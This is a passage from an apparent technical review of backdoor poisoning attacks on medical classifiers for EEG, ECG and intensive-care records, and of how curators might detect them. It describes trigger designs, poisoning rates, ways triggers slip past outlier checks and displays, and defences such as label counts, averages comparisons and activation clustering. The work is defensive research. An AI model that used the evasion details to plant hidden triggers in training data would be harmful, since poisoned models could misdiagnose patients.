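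Han and colleagues computed a separate adversarial change for each recording, and showed that they could vary one such change a thousand times and still fool the network, which left a reader no fixed shape to learn. Unlike these changes, a backdoor trigger recurs, so a reader who looked through enough poisoned records might come to recognise it.

### A pulse five times a second

The first backdoor studies on EEG used a much simpler pattern. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a rectangular pulse as the trigger, which lasts 0.02 seconds and repeats every 0.2 seconds. The models are part of brain-computer interfaces, which turn EEG signals into commands for applications such as a spelling program or a wheelchair. The researchers used three public data sets and added poisoned trials equal to about 10% of the clean training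 data. The table gives results for EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG.

| What the model recognises | People | Pulse height, as a share of the signal's standard deviation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's response to an error | 16 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 17%, 77%, 91% |
| Imagined movement of the right hand or both feet | 14 | 50%, 100%, 150% | 14%, 56%, 87% |
| The response to a picture the person was waiting for | 8 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | 6%, 98%, 98% |

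A pulse at 1% of the standard deviation sounds invisible and one at 150% sounds glaring, but the percentages are hard to compare. Meng and colleagues suggest that the raw signals differed in size because of different equipment and experiments. Slow drift could account for much of this. Suppose that a raw recording drifts with a standard deviation of 2,000 microvolts while the brain activity in it varies by only 10. A pulse of 1% would be 20 microvolts high. On a plot scaled to fit the drift, nobody would see it. Once a filter has removed the drift, the pulse would be about as large as the brain activity or larger. (These voltages are only for illustration.)

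The weakest pulse in the third data set shows the drawbacks of making a trigger too faint. EEGNet hardly learned it, and its accuracy on clean trials fell from 67% to 56%. This fits Wang and colleagues' theory, described earlier, that poisoned records too similar to clean ones only confuse the model with false labels. A simpler model did respond to the pulse in 96% of triggered trials, but its clean accuracy fell from 64% to 48%, which a developer who had expected 64% would notice. That model may have been assigning the attacker's label to many clean trials as well.

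The journal version, *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), halves the poisoning rate to 5% and replaces the imagined-movement recordings with another set, in which the pulses are 30% to 50% of the standard deviation. Both versions support the claim of stealth with plots of single trials before and after poisoning. The researchers concluded from these plots, without asking an independent reader, that the poisoned EEG "looked like normal EEG".

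### Would a reader take the pulse for interference?

Meng and colleagues chose the pulse partly because similar interference is common in EEG recordings, and they compare it to the hum from power lines. If they are right, someone reading the EEG could see the trigger and dismiss it as ordinary interference.

Five short pulses a second only partly resemble these common sources of EEG interference. Power lines produce a steady oscillation at 50 or 60 Hz. The heart leaves regular blips in many EEGs, but five a second would mean a heart rate of 300 beats a minute. An experienced EEG technician might well find the pattern odd, though apparently no published study has asked one.

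An EEG recording may still contain the trigger after software has cleaned it. In 2023 the researchers tried three common cleaning methods, and in most cases the cleaning had little effect on the attack. One method, which automatically reconstructs stretches contaminated by artefacts, did make the attack less successful on the error data.

How the reader displays the channels could matter more. EEG software can show each electrode's signal by itself, relative to the average of all electrodes, or relative to a neighbour. If an attacker adds an identical pulse to every channel, subtracting the average or a neighbour cancels it completely. The reader then sees a clean trace, but the model is still vulnerable if it receives the original signals instead of the subtracted ones.

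To get around this, the researchers also added the pulse to only 10% to 30% of the channels, and the attack generally worked about as well. But comparing neighbouring electrodes would then help the reader see the pulse, because it no longer cancels out when one electrode has it and the next doesn't. Switching between displays takes a few seconds and would be worth including in any test of whether people can see such a trigger.

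### What a spectrum would show

A frequency spectrum shows how strong a signal is at each frequency, and a pattern that repeats every 0.2 seconds can appear in it only at 5 Hz and multiples of 5 Hz. For a pulse of height *a* that lasts a tenth of each cycle, the size of the *n*th peak is:

2a × sin(πn ÷ 10) ÷ (πn)

This gives about 0.20*a* at 5 Hz and 0.19*a* at 10 Hz, and the peaks shrink to 0.05*a* at 40 Hz, where the filter for two of the three data sets cuts off. Relaxed people often have a natural peak near 10 Hz, but the brain doesn't normally produce a row of narrow, evenly spaced peaks. Flashing pictures at a steady rate during an experiment can cause such a row, and a curator would have to allow for that.

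The peaks would be hard to find in a single trial. A pulse at 30% of the standard deviation adds less than 1% to the signal's variance, and a trial from the error data lasts only 1.3 seconds.

Averaging trials makes the pulse much easier to see. That data set had about 220 poisoned trials, all from one person. If the pulse starts at the same moment in each of them, averaging leaves it at 30% while unrelated activity shrinks about fifteenfold, to 7%. EEG researchers routinely average trials because the brain's response to an error or a picture is otherwise hard to see. They could therefore find the pulse without looking for it, if they average each participant separately.

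The researchers also tested a version in which the pulse starts at a random moment in each poisoned trial. Averaging the traces would then blur the pulse, but its peaks would remain visible in an average of the spectra because their frequencies don't depend on when the pulse starts.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) write in *Professor X* that the pulse "significantly modifies the spectral distribution" and classify it as a non-stealthy attack. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map that places similar recordings close together, and they don't report how often a person or program would find the poisoned trials. Their experiments used pulses of up to 80% of the standard deviation, so their conclusion may not apply to the faintest ones. Neither version of the original study includes a spectrum.

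This gap is typical of the field. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) says that security research on brain-computer interfaces lags well behind the technology.

### Triggers made from real brain signals

*Professor X* describes an attack that should be harder to find in a spectrum. It blends part of the frequency content of a real EEG segment into other segments of the same class, leaving the labels correct. Since the added content comes from a real recording, it contains nothing foreign to EEG. The method favours high frequencies, which EEG readers tend to associate with environmental noise.

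The researchers plotted segments from an epilepsy data set and found that the poisoned ones looked almost the same as the clean ones. When the attack did not favour high frequencies, they found the change conspicuous. They also report that the attack got past several automatic defences, but again there was no test with people who read EEGs. Such a test would be particularly useful for epilepsy because experts can easily recognise the spikes and sharp waves of a seizure, as Liu and colleagues note.

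The success rates suggest that the change is easy for a model to detect even if it is hard for a person to see. When classifying imagined movements into four classes, EEGNet was right on only about 32% of clean segments, where guessing would give 25%. Yet it gave the attacker's chosen answer on 100% of segments with a trigger, even when only 5% of the training data was poisoned. The trigger was evidently far easier for the network to detect than the patterns in brain activity.

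The inequality from earlier puts a number on this. A clean segment gets any one of the four answers 25% of the time on average, so the total variation distance between clean and triggered segments must average at least 0.75 across the four triggers. The best possible observer would be right at least 87% of the time in the coin-toss game. (On the other two data sets the attack was weaker at a 5% poisoning rate, with 57% and 67% success. These figures include segments that already belonged to the target class, which makes them look somewhat better than the usual measure would.)

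Filtering can remove a trigger hidden in high frequencies. When the researchers removed the part of their method that spreads the trigger over many frequencies, a filter that blocked everything above 30 Hz reduced the attack to chance level on the emotion and imagined-movement tasks. An attacker therefore can't rely on frequencies that the model's own filter removes. Curators could inspect the signal exactly as the model receives it, since a trigger that survives the filter must be in that trace, even if it is faint.

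Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, use a trigger that mixes a little of each channel into others instead of adding a waveform. With 5% of the training data poisoned, and with different people in training and testing, the attack's success rate was between 90% and nearly 100%. They call the distortion "barely visible" and conclude that it is difficult for human eyes or a computer program to detect. Average spectra and maps of activity across the scalp also look almost identical with and without the trigger.

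But these plots show a filter that the researchers optimised for adversarial examples, with a penalty on large changes. The backdoor trigger is a different filter, which is random and had no such penalty.

A rough calculation suggests that it changes the signal much more. The random mixing weights have a stated variance of 0.05, and half of them are set to zero. With 56 channels of similar strength, the average squared change is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 times the variance of the signal, so the change would be larger than the signal. The 0.05 may instead be the standard deviation, in which case the change would be about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation. A reader might or might not notice a change of that size, and we can't tell from the published plots.

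### Programs that find spliced ECGs

Programs can find some alterations that people would probably miss. Deshpande and colleagues recorded ECGs from 54 people during seven activities, such as sitting, climbing stairs and running. They spliced pieces of one person's ECG into another person's ECG from the same activity. To hide the joins, they rescaled the signals and blended them over a few samples, for example five, or about a hundredth of a second.

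They spliced another person's signal into four-second windows in six patterns. The simplest pattern replaced the second half of the window, and the most fragmented replaced ten short pieces. Their best models reached about 98% accuracy on the simpler patterns and more than 99.5% on highly fragmented ones. The researchers expected frequent switching to be hard to spot by eye, but each join probably gives a program another chance to detect the tampering. They didn't test any human readers, so we don't know how much better the programs are than a cardiologist.

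These figures don't apply to backdoors. The models had learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of splicing, while a curator wouldn't know what kind of trigger to expect. A splice also replaces a whole stretch of heartbeat, whereas a trigger may only add a faint wave to it. Where tampering is rare, most alarms from even a program with 98% accuracy would be false, as would most alarms from human readers.

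### When nobody looks

Meng and colleagues also argue that people may not notice poisoned EEG data because it is harder to judge by eye whether an EEG is valid than whether an image is, and because users seldom look at the raw signals. The first reason is plausible, at least for one-second snippets from dozens of electrodes, although neurologists do learn to tell brain activity from artefacts. The second is probably true of most people who build or use brain-computer interfaces, but, as with unread clinical notes, a laboratory can start checking the data.

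The EEG datasets in these experiments are small enough to inspect by eye. The training data for the error task, including the poisoned trials, lasts about 52 minutes. The imagined-movement data lasts 53 minutes, and the picture data a little under two hours. At ten seconds per page, each dataset fills between 300 and 650 pages, which one person could look through in a day.

In the 2020 experiments, a curator might have noticed the poisoning from the labels, without looking at the traces, because all the poisoned trials came from one participant and had the same label. In the imagined-movement data, every other participant had half their trials labelled as right hand and half as both feet, while all 160 of the poisoned participant's trials were labelled as both feet. An attacker could avoid this pattern by spreading the poisoned trials over several people or adding some correctly labelled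 ones, but the researchers didn't test whether the attack would then work as well.

Visual inspection is harder to rely on for ECGs from watches and other wearable devices. Han and colleagues expected that such devices might soon produce millions of recordings a week, and considered it impractical for clinicians to read them all. Whether anyone looks at a recording may then depend on the model's output. If a trigger causes a false alarm, a clinician will probably check the trace and see a normal heartbeat. If it makes the model report atrial fibrillation as a normal rhythm, the recording may be stored without anyone looking at it, and even an obvious trigger would go unnoticed.

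## What can simple statistical checks find in a training set?

A curator can run automated checks on a whole training file without reading any records or training a prediction model on it. Some checks need only the file, and others also need a clean reference set. The checks rely on different assumptions, so one may detect an attack that another misses.

| Check | What it assumes | Where it fails |
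|---|---|---|
| Range and consistency rules | Clean data rarely break the rules | Altered values that remain possible |
| Outlier scores | Poisoned records are less typical than clean ones | Small changes, or triggers made of common values |
| Label rates | The curator knows the true rate and the attack changes labels | Low poisoning rates, or labels left correct |
| Duplicate and repeated-pattern searches | Clean records seldom repeat each other | Data that repeat naturally, or a trigger added to many different values |
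| Two-sample tests, such as comparing averages | The reference set comes from the same kind of patients | Differences between hospitals |
| A classifier trained to separate new records from clean ones | As above, with enough records to learn the trigger | Low poisoning rates |

No published study appears to have run any of these checks on a poisoned intensive-care file, so we have to use calculations and tests on other data to estimate how well they would work.

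### Rules about what is possible

Checking for out-of-range values catches the crudest triggers. *CatBack* describes earlier attacks on tables that set a few columns to 10% above the highest value in the data, and notes that a defender can easily find such values. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that sets some columns of network-traffic data to ten standard deviations above the average. Ten poisoned rows among 2,000 gave attack success rates of 96% and nearly 100% on two models, but anyone who sorted one of the altered columns would see those ten rows at the top. The trigger in *CatBack* avoids this by limiting values to each column's normal range.

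Consistency rules are harder to satisfy, as the examples of blood pressure and the Glasgow coma scale showed. They also become more powerful when the curator counts violations by hour. Every poisoned record carries the same trigger, so its violations fall in the same hours, while ordinary charting errors have little reason to cluster at particular hours of a stay. Suppose the trigger lowers the total Glasgow score by one point at hour 10 and leaves its three parts alone. At a 3% poisoning rate, 537 of the 17,903 training stays carry the trigger. If, for illustration, a quarter of all stays have a Glasgow reading in that hour and 1% of clean readings don't add up, the curator would find about 134 mismatches caused by the trigger and 43 ordinary ones.

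### How unusual is one poisoned record?

The strength-2 trigger of Joe and colleagues allows a more exact calculation for outlier scores. This idealised calculation assumes that the data are Gaussian, that the 17 variables are independent, and that staff measured all 816 cells.

A natural outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance between a record and the average patient, summed over the 17 variables. A clean record scores about 1 per cell, or 816 in total. The trigger has a distance of 2 in each variable, so it adds 2² × 17 = 68 to the score on average.

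| Record | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 816 | 40.4 |
| Poisoned | 884 | 43.6 |

The two groups overlap a good deal. The chance that a random poisoned record scores higher than a random clean one, which is the area under the curve, is:

Φ(68 ÷ √(40.4² + 43.6²)) = Φ(1.14) ≈ 0.87

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

Poisoned records are so rare that most flags would be false even with an area of 0.87. If the curator flags every record that scores above about 883, they will flag 5% of clean records and about half of the poisoned ones. At a 3% poisoning rate, that means about 269 correct flags and 868 false ones, so roughly three flags in four are false. A stricter threshold that flags 1% of clean records would catch only a quarter of the poisoned ones, and more than half of the flags would still be false. At a 1% poisoning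 rate, the lowest that Joe and colleagues tried, nine in ten flags at the first threshold would be false.

An observer who knows the trigger does far better. With all 17 variables fully measured, the shift along the trigger's direction is √68, or 8.2 standard deviations, and such an observer would be wrong about twice in 100,000 trials of the coin-toss game. The outlier score misses half the poison because it adds up the variation in all 816 directions, which dilutes the shift along this one. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dilution in forecasting models, where filters that judge whole samples did little when the attacker had altered only some of the channels.

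The score is worse at separating poisoned records from clean ones when cells are missing. With 43% of cells measured, the trigger adds only about 29 to an average score of 351, and the area under the curve falls to about 0.77. A threshold that flags 5% of clean records then catches about 30% of poisoned records, and five in six flagged records are clean.

Clean scores also vary more than the Gaussian calculation assumes, because a very sick patient tends to have extreme values in several variables at once. If both groups' scores were spread twice as widely, the area in the fully measured case would drop from 0.87 to about 0.72.

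As with flags from human readers, a list of flagged records can be useful to a hospital that still has its source system, even if most of the flags are false. If one flag in four is correct, an auditor who compares ten randomly chosen flagged records with the source has a 94% chance of finding at least one altered record. Without the source system, the auditor would have little way to tell altered records from those of unusual patients.

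### Outlier scores in practice

The nearest measured result on health-care records concerns fraud. *Medical Fraud and Abuse Detection System Based on Machine Learning* describes a test on 1,000 labelled records, of which 100 involved fraud or abuse. The researchers used each method to pick the 100 most suspicious records, so random guessing would have found about ten of the records involving fraud or abuse. Traditional rules found 24, and an isolation forest found 47. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random columns, and treats a record as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

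The forest therefore caught 47% of the fraudulent records and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones, close to the idealised result for the trigger. But a tenth of the records in that sample were fraudulent. If only 3% had been, about four in five flags would have been false. Fraudulent records may also be unusual for reasons that don't apply to poisoned ones.

Other clinical researchers look for implausible records. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, Röchner and Rothlauf (2023) applied two detection methods to real cancer-registry data and noted that most earlier work had used artificial anomalies. *Anomaly Detection Algorithm for Real-World Data and Evidence in Clinical Research* (Churová, Vyškovský and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding careless or fabricated entries in clinical registries. Fabricated entries are closer to poisoning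 than honest mistakes are, but a person who invents values usually isn't trying to plant the same pattern in hundreds of records.

*CatBack* ran outlier checks on backdoored tables, though not clinical ones. In a census table with 26,048 rows, 520 of them poisoned, an isolation forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. A random choice of 520 rows would have included about ten poisoned ones, so the isolation forest did worse than chance. On a much larger table of forest types, it flagged 9,296 rows and again found no poisoned ones, while a random choice of that many rows would have included about 186.

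The outlier search probably missed the poisoned rows because they were too ordinary. *CatBack* designs its trigger with a penalty that pulls altered rows towards the most common value in each column. An outlier search looks for rows far from the centre of the data, and these rows had moved closer to it. A search for suspiciously typical rows might have found them, but *CatBack* reports no such test.

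A second method, DBSCAN, treats rows outside dense clusters as outliers. In the census table it flagged 56% of the clean rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. Deleting every flagged row would have raised the share of poison from 2.0% to 3.6%. On the forest data it did somewhat better than chance, flagging 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the clean ones.

The researchers also uploaded five poisoned tables to Google's automated service for training models, which prepares the data itself. The service gave no warning, and the backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered records.

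These results show that an attacker who knows about outlier checks can make them useless, but the results don't transfer directly to the trigger of Joe and colleagues, who drew it at random from the natural variation of each variable. Their method doesn't pull records towards common values, so the trigger should make an average record slightly more unusual.

### Counting the deaths

A curator can count labels in seconds. As calculated earlier, an attacker who relabels 5% of all training records from survival to death raises the death rate from about 13.5% to 18.5%.

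Whether a curator would find a change suspicious depends on sampling error, the amount by which the rate would vary by chance between two clean files. If the curator compares the training file with a clean reference set of the same size, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.135 × 0.865 ÷ 17,903) ≈ 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points

A 5-point rise in the death rate is about 14 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. A poisoning rate of 0.4%, which was enough for the attack based on missing values, adds 72 deaths and raises the death rate to 13.9%. That is a rise of 1.1 standard errors, and more than a quarter of the time, two clean files would differ by at least that much. For the check to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm, with a 5% false alarm rate, about 0.9% of the records, or 160, would have to be poisoned.

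Clean files can also differ by more than this formula suggests. In the mortality benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, about 11.5% of test stays end in death, two percentage points lower than in the training stays. Both sets come from the same hospital and neither was poisoned, but the gap is about three standard errors, so a curator who used the test stays as the reference would have wrongly flagged the training stays.

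The check is therefore most useful when the curator can recount the deaths from the source tables, because a recount has no sampling error and even 72 extra deaths would be obvious.

### Comparing averages

A poisoned file contains the same trigger many times, so the trigger shows up in the file's average. If the attacker adds the trigger to 3% of the records, the average shifts by 3% of the trigger's size. For example, if the trigger raises heart rate by four beats per minute in a given hour, the average for that hour rises by 0.12 beats per minute.

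No single average would reveal this. With a standard deviation of 15 beats between patients, and a reference set as large as the training file, two clean averages would typically differ by about 0.16 beats. But there are 816 averages to compare. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of records could plausibly come from the same source, and one such test (Hotelling's) adds up the squared differences, each measured against its sampling error and allowing for correlations. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the total for clean data again averages 816 with a standard deviation of about 40. The poison adds:

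number of records × (poisoning rate)² × 68 ÷ 2

For 17,903 records and a 3% rate, this is 548, or nearly 14 standard deviations. The next table compares this test with the label check, with both run against a clean reference set of the same size.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned records | Death rate | Label check, in standard errors | Comparison of averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
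| 0.4% | 72 | 13.9% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 179 | 14.5% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 537 | 16.5% | 8.3 | 14 |
| 5% | 895 | 18.5% | 14 | 38 |

The comparison of averages improves with the square of the poisoning rate, so it is nearly useless at 0.4% but gives overwhelming evidence at 5%. At 3%, the rate the trigger needed to work reliably on the simplest model, both checks would clearly detect the poisoning in ideal conditions. If only 43% of the cells had readings, the 14 standard deviations would shrink to roughly 6, still far more than chance would explain.

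The difference in averages is also a rough estimate of the trigger, so a curator can score each record by how closely it resembles that difference. At a 3% poisoning rate, these scores would separate poisoned from clean records by about 5.2 standard deviations. With a threshold three standard deviations above the clean average, the curator would find about 530 of the 537 poisoned records, with about two dozen false flags. The outlier score found half of the poisoned records, with 868 false flags. Both methods score the same records, so the improvement comes entirely from combining evidence across the file.

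This result is evidence against the claim that the trigger is hard to detect at training time, but it depends on a reference set from the same population, which few hospitals have. If the reference set comes from a second hospital with sicker patients, whose heart rates are two beats higher on average, that difference is more than fifteen times the 0.12 beats caused by the poison. The test would detect a difference whether or not anyone had poisoned the file, and the "picture of the trigger" would mostly show how the hospitals differ.

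Outlier detectors face the same difficulty. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) describes an isolation forest that researchers fitted to records from the Boston database MIMIC and then applied to records from the University of Chicago Medical Center. It used a trained model's summaries of the records instead of the raw values. A detector fitted at one hospital measures what is unusual there, which can include normal practice at another hospital.

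Older records from the same hospital are usually a better reference, though new monitors or a change in admissions can also shift averages. A curator could first compare several clean years with each other to learn how large the normal changes are and which variables are stable enough to be worth testing.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

A comparison of averages can't detect a trigger that changes how values combine without moving any average. A more general method is to mix the new records with clean reference records and train a classifier to tell which set each record came from. If the classifier does better than guessing on records it hasn't seen, the two sets differ in some way. *CDMT-EHR*, discussed earlier, uses this method to compare real patients with generated ones.

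The method sounds more powerful than it is for poisoned files, because most of a poisoned file is clean. At a 3% poisoning rate, 97% of the new records are ordinary patients whom no classifier can tell from the reference patients. The total variation distance between the two sets can't exceed 0.03, so by the earlier rule the best possible accuracy is:

1/2 + (0.03 ÷ 2) = 51.5%

Even if the classifier learned the trigger perfectly, the curator would need about 6,900 unseen records to distinguish 51.5% accuracy from guessing with 80% reliability. At a 0.4% poisoning rate, the best accuracy is 50.2%, and the curator would need nearly 390,000 records, more than eighteen times as many as the whole benchmark contains.

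It would therefore be better to look at the records that the classifier is most certain belong to the new set than at its overall accuracy. If the classifier has learned the trigger, most of these records should be poisoned, even if its overall accuracy is poor.

The same limit helps a curator interpret a high score. An accuracy of 70% means that the distance between the sets is at least 0.4, which a 3% poisoning rate can't produce. The classifier has probably detected a harmless difference, such as a different thermometer or a new rounding rule. The curator would have to remove these differences one by one before the classifier could detect a small amount of poison, and might remove the trigger along with them.

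### Searching for repetition

Some attacks can be detected without a reference set because they repeat something that seldom repeats in clean data. The copied masks in the missing-value attack are the clearest example. The value trigger of Joe and colleagues leaves no such copies because the attacker adds it to different patients' readings, so the resulting values all differ.

Duplicates are also common in some ordinary data. Nassiri and colleagues found that 722,725 of the 1,772,641 rows in one network-traffic collection (about 41%) were exact duplicates, which they deleted before their experiments.

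In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested a duplicate check on 30 public data sets, and it found every poisoned row. The models in that study predict from labelled example rows they receive at the moment of use. The attacker copies the row whose prediction they want to change, gives the copy a false label and places it among the examples. This isn't a backdoor, since it has no trigger that works on other rows, but a curator could use the same kind of check.

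The check falsely flagged 2% of clean rows on average, but 29% in a mammography data set, where one row had 708 exact duplicates among the clean examples. That table has only six columns, which makes coincidental matches far more likely than in a table of 816 cells. Alparslan points out that the check would miss a row that was merely similar to the target. The check was also given the row to look for, whereas a curator would have to compare all the rows with each other.

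Repeated patterns are harder to find than exact copies. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a way to search the training data of forecasting models, which learn to continue a series such as traffic or electricity use. To plant a backdoor in such a model, an attacker inserts the trigger many times and follows it each time with a false continuation. The attacker can vary the trigger, but the continuations must have something in common or the model won't learn what to predict.

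The search first finds movements that are unusual for their time of day. It then tests whether their shapes are more alike than the shapes seen in the same channels at the same time on other days. This comparison keeps the morning rush hour from being flagged as an attack. Finally, the search checks whether the pattern remains after subtracting what can be predicted from the other channels. It needs neither clean data nor a trained forecasting model.

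In the main tests, the search found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels and wrongly flagged 124 others. On the five clean data sets, it flagged 16 channels. Detecting and repairing suspicious channels took one to fourteen minutes on a single processor core.

Obioma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and could run it on every planned attack. The search still found 351 of 352 attacked channels. It missed one electricity channel, where the attacker could keep a working backdoor, but only by giving up 95 of 96 channels.

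An intensive-care file lacks most of what this method relies on, because a 48-hour stay covers only two daily cycles and leaves few other days to compare with. The method also performed worst on a weather series with 21 channels, the data set closest in size to the benchmark's 17 variables. It flagged 8 channels there that nobody had attacked.

Obioma and colleagues show that the error in estimating the planted pattern shrinks with the square root of the number of times the pattern occurs, so each repetition that helps the model learn also gives the defender more evidence. The same argument applies to the comparison of averages, with hours since admission in place of the time of day.

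### Does a larger pool hide the poison?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that combining data from many hospitals can make poisoned records impossible to find. In their example, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 records each, and 250 of the records from one hospital are poisoned. That is 0.025% of the million pooled records, which they call "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection".

The percentage is right, but it depends on which records are counted. The same 250 records are 1.25% of the 20,000 from the affected hospital. Suppose the 250 records are survivors relabelled as deaths, every hospital has a true death rate of 13.5%, and the curator has an equally large set of clean records for comparison.

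| Where the curator counts | Rise in death rate | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 hospitals together | 0.025 points | 0.048 points | 0.5 |
| The affected hospital alone | 1.25 points | 0.34 points | 3.7 |

The rise is well within chance in the pooled data, but in the hospital's own data the same rise would be very unlikely if the file were clean, even after correcting for the 50 hospitals tested. Pooling weakened the check by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50. The curator can undo this by noting which hospital each record came from.

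A check on the death rate has to compare the training set with earlier data from the same hospital. Death rates vary between hospitals because their patients differ, so a comparison with another hospital could easily miss a rise of 1.25 percentage points.

Pooling barely weakens checks that count copies. If the 250 records shared one mask, a pool of a million records would still contain 250 copies of it. Chance matches become more common as the pool grows, but 250 identical, well-filled masks would still be highly unusual.

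Abtahi and colleagues planted no records and ran no detector to test their claim. Elsewhere they suggest that the higher poisoning rate in a small collection, such as 250 images out of 10,000, helps an attacker evade statistical detection. But a higher rate makes poisoning easier to detect with checks based on rates and averages, because 2.5% poisoning shifts those figures a hundred times as much as 0.025% in a file of the same size.

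Their underlying concern is still reasonable. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned records, as they conclude from earlier studies, a larger pool weakens checks on the whole pool without making the attack harder. They also consider attackers who spread small amounts of poison over many hospitals. With five poisoned records in each of 50 hospitals, counting deaths at each hospital would not reveal the attack. But that attack requires access to 50 hospitals, while the original example needed only one insider.

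In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patient records. Because the coordinator cannot see the records, only the hospital holding the poisoned data can run these checks, and it won't report a problem if it is the attacker.

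## Does data that looks clean leave traces in the trained model?

The developer of a trained model can examine what it computes for each record, which isn't visible in the data alone. At each layer, a neural network turns the 816 cells of an intensive-care record into a new list of numbers, and these numbers are called internal features or activations. The prediction depends only on the last list, so if adding the trigger to a survivor's record changes the prediction to death, it must also change the numbers in that list.

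The outlier score was weakened by giving the trigger's direction no more weight than any of the other 815. Training also helps with this problem. The trigger's direction predicts the false labels, so training strengthens the network's response to it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports that its detection method failed on the raw pixels of photographs but worked on the features of a network trained on them.

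Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compared two ways of separating clean from poisoned images of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Sorting the raw images into two groups put only 58.6% of them in the correct group, while sorting them by the network's features put 99.97% in the correct group.

### Activation clustering

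The method of Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train the model on the untrusted file.
2. Run every training record through the model and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the records by label, and treat each label separately.
4. Compress each record's activations to about ten numbers.
5. Split the records with each label into two groups of similar records (k-means clustering).

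In the mortality example, the model would use signs of illness to predict death for patients who really died, and the trigger to predict death for survivors whose records were poisoned. The two kinds of record should therefore have different features, even though they share a label and a prediction.

The split alone doesn't show that a class is poisoned, because k-means always produces two groups. One way to judge the groups is by size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while in a poisoned class the smaller group's share was about equal to the share of poisoned data. Size therefore can't identify a class that is 30% poisoned, because a clean class can split the same way.

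A developer can also calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Two of the ten poisoned classes that Chen and colleagues examined scored no higher than some clean ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the scores overlapped more for backdoors that exist in models nobody has poisoned, and many sets of clean images received the most suspicious scores.

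The most reliable test for poisoning was to train a new model without the suspect group of records and then use it to classify that group. For clean groups, the new model gave the recorded label at least 3.5 times as often as the most common other label. For poisoned groups, the ratio was at most 0.13.

### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues also starts with the features of all records that share a label. The developer subtracts the average and finds the direction in which the features vary most. If a poisoned group lies far from the rest, it causes much of the variation, so this direction points roughly towards it. Each record's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The developer deletes the records with the highest scores and retrains the model.

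The developer must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the method removes one and a half times that many. Tran and colleagues tested it with 250 or 500 poisoned photographs added to 5,000 clean ones with the same label. Usually fewer than ten poisoned photographs remained, and often none. The most that remained was 57 of 250, for the weakest backdoor, which had worked on only 74% of triggered images before the removal and worked on 2% after retraining.

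They also prove that the method separates the two groups if their average features are far enough apart:

gap ≥ √(6 ÷ poisoned share of the label) standard deviations

The method can work with a smaller gap, but the formula shows that a group is harder to find when it makes up a smaller share of the data. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the method did much worse in other tests, removing fewer than half of the poisoned images in a large photograph collection and fewer than 30% in a set of traffic signs, and that the backdoors still worked after retraining. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a later version called SPECTRE detects weak signals better because it estimates the normal variation of the features in a way that outliers can't easily distort.

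| What the developer needs | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| The training file with its labels | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model's internal features | Yes | Yes |
| A clean reference set | No | No |
| A guess at the amount of poison | Only to judge groups by size | Yes |

Neither method needs a clean reference set, which is an advantage over comparing averages between files. But a hospital that buys a model without its training file can't use either.

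### Small changes to the image, large changes in the model

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether triggers that barely change an image also leave little trace in the model. They compared ten attacks on four collections of photographs, mostly at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, which gave 76 combinations of attack, collection and rate. For each combination, they measured the difference the backdoor makes in the input image, the model's internal features and its parameters. The feature measures show how far triggered images lie from clean ones inside the model, and the parameter measures show whether a few channels (groups of parameters that respond to one kind of pattern) carry the backdoor.

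They then calculated rank correlations, which are +1 if two measures put the attacks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages within each collection:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
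| Input with parameter | −0.28 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 |

The size of the change to the image therefore barely predicts how visible the backdoor is in the features. The correlation of −0.28 suggests that triggers which change the image less may even leave larger traces in the parameters, but this is uncertain. When Tajalli and colleagues pooled all four collections, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.07.

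No attack left the smallest footprint in all three places. The next table gives each attack's average percentile, where 0 is the smallest footprint.

| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (slightly coarser colours) | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Patch (designed to blend in among the features) | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Grond (designed to spread over many parameters) | 42 | 33 | 19 |
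| BadNets (a small visible patch) | 37 | 70 | 69 |

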